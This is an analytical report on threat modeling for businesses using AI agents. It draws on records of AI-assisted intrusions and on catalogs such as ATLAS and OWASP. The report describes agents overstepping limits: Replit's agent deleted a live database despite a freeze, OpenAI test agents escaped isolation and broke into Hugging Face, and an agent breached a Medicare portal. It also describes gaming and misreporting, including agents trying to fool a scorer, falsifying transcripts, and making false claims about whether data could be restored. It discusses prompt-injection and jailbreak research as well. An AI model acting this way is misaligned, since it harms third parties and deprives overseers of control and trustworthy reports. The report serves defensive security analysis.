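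The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a change in the attackers, but say better detection may have contributed. Anthropic may have started catching serious attackers it used to miss, and its investigators may have found more evidence about each account, such as a victim, which would raise the score for the same behavior.

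People's requests to Claude changed less than the scores did. The median account used it for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Those shifts suggest more use of Claude during live break-ins, but a detector that had become better at spotting them would produce the same pattern. The number of attackers using AI may well be growing, as the study reports, but a rising share within a hand-picked sample can't establish that.

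### Why skill is a poor guide

Ranking attackers by skill worked badly on the accounts examined in Anthropic's study, and this is the study's most useful result for threat modeling. Many threat models use such a ranking, in which a hobbyist knows a few tricks, a criminal gang knows more, and a government's hackers can do nearly anything.

Technical skill is part of the score, so the team compared it with the rest of the score and found a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each factor could account for, about 8% and 7%. The median account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have pointed to a well-resourced and mature operation five years earlier.

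Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. The difference is partly due to how the score works, since someone moving through a network already has a victim and will tend to earn points for impact.

The skill result also needs some caution. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who gives a capable agent a two-line instruction might look like a beginner. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding bans, and their absence from the data could weaken the correlation. Still, a defender who assumed that unskilled attackers use only a few techniques would have been wrong about many of these accounts.

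### An agent that linked the stages together

One attacker in the study, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic exposed the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. VentureBeat describes the group as suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work against 30 targets.

GTG-1002 stood out for how it organized the work rather than for how many techniques it used. It used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. A typical account in the study had Claude write code to prepare for an attack. GTG-1002 instead built software around Claude Code that let the agent run ordinary security-testing tools, read the results and choose the next step. The agent looked for weaknesses, broke in, gathered credentials, used them to reach other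 systems and prepared data for removal. People set the goals and directed the final download.

When the study came out in June 2026, ATT&CK had entries for the individual steps but none for an agent that links them together and decides what to do next. An analyst who coded this campaign in ATT&CK would have produced a list much like one for an ordinary intrusion. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics, and report that Anthropic is discussing the matter with MITRE.

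Their diagnosis is plausible, but it relies heavily on one case. The group also compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which would have earned it many points for impact regardless of how it did the work. To test the idea properly, the team would need to rate every account on how much it let the agent decide and check whether that rating predicts harm better than skill does.

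### The breach of Mexican government systems

GTG-1002 was apparently a state-backed group, so it might have managed a similar campaign with more people and no AI. The same is harder to argue for the breach of Mexican government systems, which MITRE now lists as an ATT&CK campaign. Check Point reports that a single operator compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, reaching tax records, civil registry data, patient files and electoral infrastructure. The findings come from the Israeli company Gambit Security. According to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*, the attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extensively to plan and carry out the attack.

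The evidence of AI's role is unusually direct because investigators recovered material from attacker-controlled servers. A victim's logs might show a fast intruder, but they wouldn't normally show who or what chose the commands. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) mentions more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code. A second security company, Dragos, studied 350 files and other traces from the attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area. The vast majority were malicious scripts written by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026).

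The size of the breach is less certain. ThaiCERT's March report gives at least ten agencies, including a financial institution, instead of nine. VentureBeat refers to the records of 195 million taxpayers, but Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure presumably includes companies, people who have died, or duplicates.

Check Point calls AI "the operational core of the attack". CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers described a more modest role for AI across 2025 as a whole, writing that attackers used it to "accelerate and optimize their existing techniques", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. The two descriptions are compatible, because one person could do a team's work with familiar methods, and their familiarity would not reduce the harm to victims. But nobody knows how far the same person would have got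 without AI.

### The rise in late 2026

Through most of 2026, officials expected AI to increase the number of attacks but had not yet seen the increase they expected. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks, but experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

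Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If that is right, the rise had already begun when the earlier warning came out. Victims need time to notice and report an attack, so "not yet observed" is weak evidence about the most recent couple of months.

The NCSC blames the rise in AI-driven attacks on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model run an attack with little supervision. Developers made them for red teams, but criminals combine them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, who may be selling some of the keys stolen from AI gateways. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency thinks the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. But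 the agency also stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least until somebody builds a framework that prioritizes stealth.

In a Reuters survey of 16 companies, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), most companies reported many more breaches in October, often 30% to 100% more than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026. The consultancy Sygnia reported three times as many attacks as in October 2025. The count was flat at Sophos and Huntress. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no more severe ones, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the claim that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders.

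These figures count breaches of every kind, so they can't show how many involved AI. Some companies also counted requests for help instead of completed investigations, so one breach could add to several companies' totals. Sygnia, for example, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June, and those victims presumably called other companies. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that the British prime minister and the Canadian government each attributed recent attacks on public systems to AI.

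### What the accounting firm should now assume

The owner of a twelve-person firm now has reason to doubt that a clumsy attacker will try one trick and leave, or that a skilled one will look for richer targets. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and told the agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a common kind of website flaw in 90 minutes. If an attempt takes so little effort, being small protects a firm less than it used to.

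So the entry for the attacker's capabilities needs to change. It is prudent to assume that even an unskilled attacker can check every system the firm has on the internet within hours, and come back the next day. A forgotten test server or an old token that nobody canceled then becomes a more serious problem, and a fix delayed until the end of the month may come too late. CyberScoop also reports that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which would make programs that recognize only known malware less effective.

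The attacker's goals probably don't need the same revision. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change them fundamentally. The list of entry points may also stay much the same, since the attacks the agency has seen used known weaknesses. This fits its earlier forecast for the period to 2027, which predicted more and worse intrusions through improved versions of existing methods. In that forecast, the agency also expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. That assumption looks less safe after one person broke into nine government agencies.

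The finding that nothing is novel could also soon be out of date. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. This was a laboratory result, but if attackers get similar models, they may find flaws in internet-facing software before vendors can fix them. Such software already tops Verizon's and Mandiant's lists of entry points, and installing updates promptly would then protect it less well.

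By taking over tedious work, AI agents also weaken one argument for leaving laborious attacks out of a threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues found that phishers preferred simple tricks, which makes sense for criminals who have to do the trial and error themselves. A fraudster would find it dull to test many wordings of the poisoned invoice, but an agent could do it overnight.

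## What harm have agents done with no attacker involved?

Some agents have deleted data or broken into computers without anyone asking them to. A threat model built only from observed attackers leaves these losses out, because there is no attacker whose goals or entry points it could describe. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues class 87 of the 184 events that did real harm as safety failures, with no attacker involved. Up to 43 of those 87 may involve self-driving vehicles and similar machines, which would leave at least 44 that do not.

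### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and according to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

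The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the safeguards that could have protected the live data had never been set up. SaaStr explains that the agent had direct access to that data, and that the app used one database for both testing and real use.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did, according to Fortune (2025). It also said it had deleted the data because it panicked when its queries came back empty. That statement is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for nearly anything it has done, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the organization's incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, which contradicts Lemkin's own account.

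Replit's chief executive soon announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the test database, a fix that works regardless of why the agent deleted the data. The accounting firm's owner, thinking only about fraudsters, might never consider that the agent could delete half the client list while tidying it. A backup that the agent can't reach would let the firm restore the list, and would also help against ransomware.

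### The break-in at Hugging Face

Replit's agent damaged the project it was working on, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted another company while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

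OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. By the next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By July 12, they had spread to several clusters, or groups of servers, and collected credentials for databases and cloud accounts. They obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster before a security alert on July 19 led to their discovery.

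METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three people to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, but of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. A few agents declined, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

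On July 21, OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions, but this explanation was incomplete. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They sought other test runs stored at Hugging Face to help them fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

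The evidence for this motive is better than it was for Replit's agent, because these agents wrote down their reasoning before and during the attack instead of explaining it afterwards. But Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without the report noting it. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze it, and caught it making mistakes. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Pustozerova's team had warned that a compromised agent might alter its own logs, but nobody had compromised these agents.

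OpenAI ran these tests with several safeguards off. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and left out the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its public products. It wasn't running the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the agents lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding those instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less common. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both findings itself, after it knew what to look for.

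### The breach of a health portal

An OpenAI agent was researching medicine spending, not taking a hacking test, when it broke into an Australian government website on June 19, 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

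The harm was small. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, not anyone's medical records. He also said that the system had not been "in any way compromised", but the agency that runs the portal would surely have called it a compromise if a person had done what the agent did. According to OpenAI's message to the agency, the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file.

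The agency didn't notice the intrusion on its own. OpenAI identified it by August 12, while reviewing old agent runs, but waited until September 10, 83 days after the breach, to email a mailbox meant for tips from the public. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who argues that if a well-resourced AI company can't see this happening in real time, other organizations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

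### Safety failure or intrusion?

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion involving stolen credentials, exploited flaws and movement between servers. It was also a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own system had done something nobody wanted. Most catalogs can record only one of these descriptions, although both are correct.

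The table shows how the three cases would probably look in a catalog of human adversaries, such as ATT&CK, and in a catalog of harms, such as the OECD's monitor.

| Case | Catalog of adversaries | Catalog of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | No entry, because nobody attacked | A company lost its live data for a time |
| Hugging Face | Familiar techniques, but no human attacker to name | A company lost private data and credentials |
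| Medicare portal | Exploitation of a public website, again with no human attacker | Little or no harm, so perhaps only a hazard |

Someone relying on the first catalog would miss the Replit incident, and someone relying on the second might overlook the Medicare breach, even though the agent got into a government server. Verizon's scheme, VERIS, has a different problem. It separates external actors from internal ones, but the same agents were external to Hugging Face and internal to OpenAI.

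Pustozerova and colleagues trace the problem to safety work protecting outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. Reporting in ordinary computer security assumes that a malicious actor exploits a system and that the system's operator is the one harmed. Hugging Face was a harmed operator, but it's doubtful that anyone in the case was a malicious actor.

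The law has a similar gap. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is an offense only if a person does it "knowingly". OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "unauthorised access" (*Press conference*, 2026), and a government taskforce is examining whether it broke the law.

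### Does the agent belong among the adversaries?

Companies already plan for employees who misuse their access, and their threat models could include agents in much the same way. Security guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, doesn't call agents adversaries, but it recommends similar safeguards: approval points for higher-risk actions, explicit limits on what agents may plan and do by themselves, and alerts for unauthorized behavior.

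The accounting firm's owner can look up which files the agent can open and which accounts it can use, but can only guess what a fraudster is able to do. An agent's goal is much harder to predict. The agent that intruded at Hugging Face was trying to fool a check that didn't exist, which nobody would have listed as a likely motive for an intruder there. An entry for an agent should therefore depend mainly on what it can reach, and less on what its goal might be.

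An owner who treats the agent as a possible adversary should also check its reports against independent evidence. Until Lemkin checked, he had only the agent's word on whether the backups had survived. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI are a stronger reason to keep logs where an agent can't change them.

One argument for keeping safety and security separate is that investigators need different information for each. Those investigating a break-in by a criminal group look for how it got in and for signs of who did it. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know how a misbehaving agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. Hugging Face could not have answered the question about training from its own logs, however good they were. Pustozerova and colleagues limit their proposed report to security incidents,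 partly because these require more information about an attacker, but they think their description of the agent could also be used for safety failures.

The remedies also differ. OpenAI is changing its training so that models earn credit for stopping when a task is impossible, which it can't do with human criminals. Hugging Face, however, had to close the holes in its systems regardless of who had used them. Grouping the two kinds of event together would also make the record of attackers less useful, since the behavior of 700 agents stuck on a test is little evidence of what fraudsters will try next. "Adversary" is also a misleading word for Replit's agent, which showed no sign of working against Lemkin. A team that took the word literally might look for hidden motives instead of setting up the second database it needed.

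These arguments apply to different tasks, so a company can accept most of both. It has good reason to set an agent's permissions as if the agent might do the worst thing they allow, because limits on access work whether the cause is an attacker, a training fault or a mistake. It should record the cause separately when it investigates or counts incidents, so that a break-in by an agent under test isn't counted as a criminal campaign.

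For the accounting firm, a Replit-style mistake is the more immediate worry. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins lacked important safeguards, while the firm's agent is a finished product that should have its safeguards on. The owner's entry for the agent only needs to list what it could delete, send or pay without asking anyone, and which of those actions the firm could not undo. Other people's agents need no separate entry, because if one breaks into the firm's server, the firm has to deal with it like any other intruder.

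## Where do catalogs and security tests differ from the record?

OWASP's list of risks for agents gives attacks on messages between agents their own category, but groups stolen credentials with several other problems. Attackers' behavior so far suggests doing the opposite. Attackers relied on somebody else's credentials in at least four of the six compromises from 2025 and 2026, but neither those cases nor the decoys and web scans showed any tampering with messages between agents.

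### What catalogs name and the record barely shows

The table lists attacks that appear in OWASP's list or in ATLAS, each with the closest case among the incidents, decoys and scans above.

| Attack in the catalogs | Closest case |
|---|---|
| Tampering with messages between agents | Laboratory attacks |
| Planting false information in an agent's memory | HiddenLayer's demonstration on OpenClaw, which left lasting instructions behind |
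| Faults that spread from agent to agent | OpenAI's agents drawing one another into the Hugging Face break-in, with no attacker |
| Reconstructing training data from a model's answers | Research papers |
| Controlling an agent through text it reads | Thousands of planted instructions, and the Cline compromise, which reportedly began with one |

Catalogs and security tests differ most clearly from the record on attacks through messages between agents, but the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that attackers avoid this method. A decoy that imitates a model server has no second agent to write to, and a web scan can't see private messages. The attack also requires a group of agents whose messages an outsider can reach. Without a count of the companies that run such groups, the lack of cases could mean few attackers or few targets.

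The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to an attack on communication, since agents used a message board to organize it. But nobody forged or altered the messages. The break-in would probably count as a cascading failure instead under the rules that Kumar and colleagues use to sort the Agent Incident Registry into OWASP's categories.

### What the record shows and catalogs blur

The registry's rule for OWASP's third category, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers any abuse of delegation, credentials, authorization, identity or inherited privileges. The category would include both a criminal who steals the accounting firm's mailbox token and a bookkeeper who gets the owner's agent to open payroll files she isn't allowed to see. The firm could limit the first problem with tokens that expire quickly, but for the second, the agent would have to check who is asking. The evidence that criminals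 steal tokens is strong because several victims have confirmed it.

Stolen computing time has no category of its own in OWASP's list for agents. If a thief ran a model on a firm's key, the case would probably fall under identity abuse, or under supply chains if a poisoned package had stolen the key. The decoys recorded many attempts to steal computing time, including by strangers who connected their own agents to somebody else's model. There is less evidence of actual losses, and a decoy that looks like a free model will attract people who want one. ATLAS covers this kind of theft better, with a case study of criminals who resold access to other people's models.

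Rogue Agents, the tenth category, may be the broadest. The registry's rule includes both agents that behave harmfully outside their intended function and agents that an adversary operates. Replit's agent, which deleted a database by mistake, could therefore share a category with the agent that a criminal used against Mexican government systems. A separate backup would help with a deletion like Replit's but wouldn't keep out the criminal's agent.

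### Why the registry's OWASP counts can't rank risks

Counting the incidents in each category may not settle such questions. Kumar and colleagues assigned OWASP codes to 451 of the registry's 487 records. They marked the other 36 as out of scope, mostly because those records involve failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI.

OWASP's categories overlap, so the 451 records have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records have more than one. A category can therefore have a high count because it overlaps with many others.

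Many of the codes also come from fixed rules that read the other fields in a record. For 175 records, the rules supplied every code. Another 271 kept at least one code the curator had assigned earlier, and the team overrode the rules in five. Because rules apply consistently, a loosely worded one will inflate its category every time. The rules also left no record in scope without a code, so the complete coverage is weak evidence that OWASP's list covers everything. Kumar and colleagues say that the counts don't support rankings of risk, and offer the codes as an index for finding cases.

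The registry avoids one source of bias. Enkrypt AI says the team gathers leads by type of source and never by type of attack, so it didn't look for cases to fill a particular category. But the rules for what to include still matter a great deal, and a consultant could easily get a different "top risk" from the registry and from each of two other collections. AIMultiple, an industry research firm, collected 192 incidents from March 2016 to May 2026. Its largest category is defamation and fabrication, such as invented accusations and fake legal citations, many of which the registry would exclude because an agent took no action. The online index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, which it also maps to OWASP's categories.

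### What one widely used test leaves out

Security tests differ from the record in other ways. InjecAgent, published in 2024, tests whether an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has planted in the output of one of its tools. Its designers combined 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues compared these with the registry's 12 "surfaces", the kinds of system involved in an incident. Every case is an indirect prompt injection, and together the cases cover three surfaces:

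| Surface | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine | 0 | 0% |

The shares come directly from the designers' choice of tools, because each tool appears with the same 62 attacks. Seven tools represent office assistants, seven represent browser agents and three represent coding agents. The test has no cases for tool servers, skills, memory stores or groups of agents.

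The result of three in twelve is better than it sounds. One of the twelve surfaces is "other", and Kumar and colleagues had to judge which real product each simulated tool most resembles. InjecAgent also tests only one kind of attack, by design. No test of this type could show much about token theft, because a thief who has the token doesn't need the agent to obey any instructions.

The lack of accidents is a more serious omission. The agent itself acted in 82 of the registry's 92 safety failures, and 77 of those 82 did real harm. The accountant's agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still delete the client list by mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest looking for such failures by varying an agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system and how the agent recovers from errors, without adding hostile text.

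### What researchers have tested

Other tests have gaps similar to InjecAgent's. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had attacked an agent and released code, data or other materials. Most of the 22 concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its own rules), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups. The studies focused less on whether an attacker can get around human approval or whether a compromise survives from one session to the next.

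Thirteen of the 22 studies assume an attacker who can't see inside the model, which is realistic for someone emailing the accounting firm. Five assume full access. Only seven tested a defense as well as an attack. Several used malicious tool servers, but judging by the threats Baek and colleagues list for each study, none stole an agent's token or poisoned a software update.

Attacks on messages between agents have thus been tested more than they have been observed. One study, AiTM, intercepted messages in a chain of three agents answering multiple-choice questions and got them to change their answers in a way the attacker had chosen. In another, MAMA, one agent in a group of four to six tried to extract invented personal details from another agent.

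The two studies also tried different ways of connecting the agents. Chains were particularly vulnerable to AiTM's attacks, but chains and trees generally leaked less than other arrangements in MAMA. These results don't conflict, because the attacker in AiTM changed messages and the one in MAMA tried to learn a secret. A company therefore can't pick the safest arrangement from either study alone. Both attacks work in a laboratory, but changing an exam answer there doesn't show that an attacker could steal a payment.

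Other tests are more realistic. AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task in a simulated workplace, and MCPTox uses real tool servers. AgentLAB plants false memories in one phase and exploits them in a later one, much like the attack with the false supplier account.

The scores are hard to compare, however, because an "attack success rate" can mean that a model wrote forbidden text, chose a malicious tool or completed a harmful task. Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten of these come from studies among the 22, so they add little independent evidence. Because the review required public materials, some of the gaps may reflect what researchers release rather than what they test.

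### What vendors want researchers to report

Vendors' policies affect which flaws reach the record, since many of the registry's records come from people who reported a flaw in a product. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public channel for reporting flaws at 36% of them, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI problems. The table shows how often those policies accept or exclude some of the main problems.

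| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues then examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated up to December 2024, involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples, which together made up less than 10% of incidents.

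This difference doesn't show that the policies are wrong. A vendor invites reports of problems it can reproduce and fix. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, and OpenAI argues that flaws in a model's behavior can't be fixed directly. A chatbot's offensive output can do harm without giving an attacker access to any system.

How the policies treat prompt injection matters more for the accounting firm. Of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection, four exclude it, so a researcher who found the invoice attack in one of those vendors' products might have little reason to report it. Another vendor's policy accepts certain AI flaws only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. An invoice that made the agent change a client's bank details would meet that condition.

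The comparison is also of little use for understanding agents specifically, because the incidents cover AI of every kind and end in 2024, before any of the six compromises. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had such a policy and still fixed a prompt-injection flaw.

### Were threats missing from ATLAS?

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find gaps in ATLAS. It reports 26 attack scenarios that ATLAS lacked, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from research papers, but describes all 26 using techniques that ATLAS already had. For example, four of the 12 database cases are direct prompt injections. The gaps were therefore more in ATLAS's examples than in the kinds of attack it covered.

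Some of the 12 hardly belong in a catalog of attacks on AI. In one, a thief stole $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, by exploiting a flaw in ordinary program code. In another, poachers got past a wildlife park's security system and killed four rhinos. Two more concern Tesla's Autopilot and seem to describe the same research.

The search method makes such results likely. The team used software to search the database for words such as "attack", then checked each of the 254 matches against its description. A search like this can pick up attacks unrelated to AI and miss a theft or leak that the reporter described in other words.

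The researchers picked the 14 papers by hand as a starting point. For the wider literature, a language model wrote a search query that named attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The query found 4,820 papers, the team drew a random sample of 300, and GPT-4o extracted the threats. A query that names particular attacks will mostly find papers about those attacks. Two security professionals checked where the team had placed each flaw within an AI system and agreed closely, but that check didn't test whether the search found the right cases. The study also gives prompt injection the identifier DIS-T1525, although ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML.T", so anyone using its mappings should check them first.

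Foundjem and colleagues compared these cases with an edition of ATLAS that had 26 case studies. That number has since more than doubled, so ATLAS may now include some of the missing examples.

### Could poor detection explain the differences?

An attack can be missing from the record because nobody noticed it, or because whoever noticed it kept it private. A catalog may therefore be right to include an attack that the record omits.

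This explanation is quite plausible for memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which leave little evidence for an ordinary investigation to find. It's also plausible for attackers who reconstruct training data, because their questions can look like any customer's and no data goes missing. Piao and colleagues likewise warn that technical attacks may not become public, either because the vendor quietly fixes the flaw or the attacker is never found.

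Poor detection is a weaker explanation for the gap between catalogs and the record when attacks target messages between agents. A company that logs only its agents' final actions might never see that someone had changed a message, but it would be more likely to notice a loss than to find its cause. If criminals were widely using this method to redirect payments, companies should be finding many payments they couldn't explain. Poor detection could hide a few such attacks much more easily than many. Faults that spread between agents should be even harder to miss because several systems would go wrong at once, though a company might record the event as an ordinary outage.

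Detection can't explain what the tests leave out. InjecAgent's cases are public, and they include no accidents. Detection also can't explain why vendors exclude harmful output, because the public notices such output more easily than most security flaws.

By contrast, thefts of tokens and computing time often leave a large bill or a malicious package that anyone can inspect, so they probably look more common than they are relative to attacks that leave neither.

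## How far should the record decide what goes into a threat model?

The catalogs list far more attacks than the accounting firm's consultant can check. EC-Council counts 170 techniques in ATLAS, and at half an hour each, checking them all for one email agent would take 85 hours, or more than two working weeks. The consultant has to leave something out, and attacks that nobody has recorded are the obvious ones to drop. Few people dispute that recorded attacks belong in a threat model, but people disagree about unrecorded ones.

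### The case for following the record

Apruzzese and colleagues argued that companies should start with common threats because they have to pay for every defense. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applied a similar test, whether a real attacker would gain anything, to ATLAS's case studies and to other attacks that researchers had called "real-world". Some of these attacks were carried out by academics on working products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack those products or how much risk there was. The paper favored cheaper ways of managing the risk over making the model itself resistant to attack.

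*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that watches network traffic for intruders. It cites Apruzzese's team as saying there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to get past such software. It adds that a real attacker can't see the gradients or send the software test queries, and that most defenses against these attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. The lack of access strengthens the argument, because even a determined attacker would struggle without it. This doesn't help the accounting firm much, since anyone can email its agent.

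Attackers' preferences are the other main reason to follow the record. Pustozerova and colleagues cite earlier research showing that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks on the model, because the simpler methods are cheaper and more reliable. The two studies they cite predate today's agents, but the preference probably still holds, since most visitors who attacked the decoy servers and most of the intruders in the six compromises from 2025 and 2026 also used ordinary methods.

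Long lists of possible attacks might also crowd out basic work. An afternoon the consultant spends on reconstructing training data leaves less time for canceling old tokens, which have done real damage. Slow cancellation made the later waves of the Nx attack possible, and Cline's staff deleted the wrong token. The worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether long lists make such lapses more common.

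Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes comments sent to NIST on how to secure agents. The most common view, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and the trade group USTelecom, is that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents instead of building a new one. Large companies have already spent heavily on complying with those frameworks, so they benefit from keeping them. They may still be right, because many attacks on agents have relied on weaknesses that the frameworks already cover.

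### The case for looking further

Pustozerova and colleagues think sophisticated attacks deserve attention before they become common, because the harm could be large and an agent's autonomy could make it larger.

A rare attack can matter more than a common one. Suppose the accounting firm loses $400 to a fake invoice five times a year, or $2,000 in total. It also has a 1-in-200 chance each year of an attack that costs $1 million, which averages $5,000 a year. A ranking by frequency would put the fake invoices first. Even the $5,000 average understates the danger, since a firm of twelve people might not survive a $1 million loss. Real losses are just as uneven. The October 2026 theft from Binance cost $6.34 billion and the tampering with Amazon's coding assistant apparently cost its users nothing, yet each would count as one incident.

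The record also goes out of date as attackers change their methods. Email phishing's share of Mandiant's investigations fell so far between 2022 and 2025 that a company still planning around the 2022 figure would have been preparing for the wrong attacks. Those investigations concern ordinary intrusions, which companies have studied for decades. Methods of attacking agents may well change faster, because both the agents and attackers' tools are changing within months.

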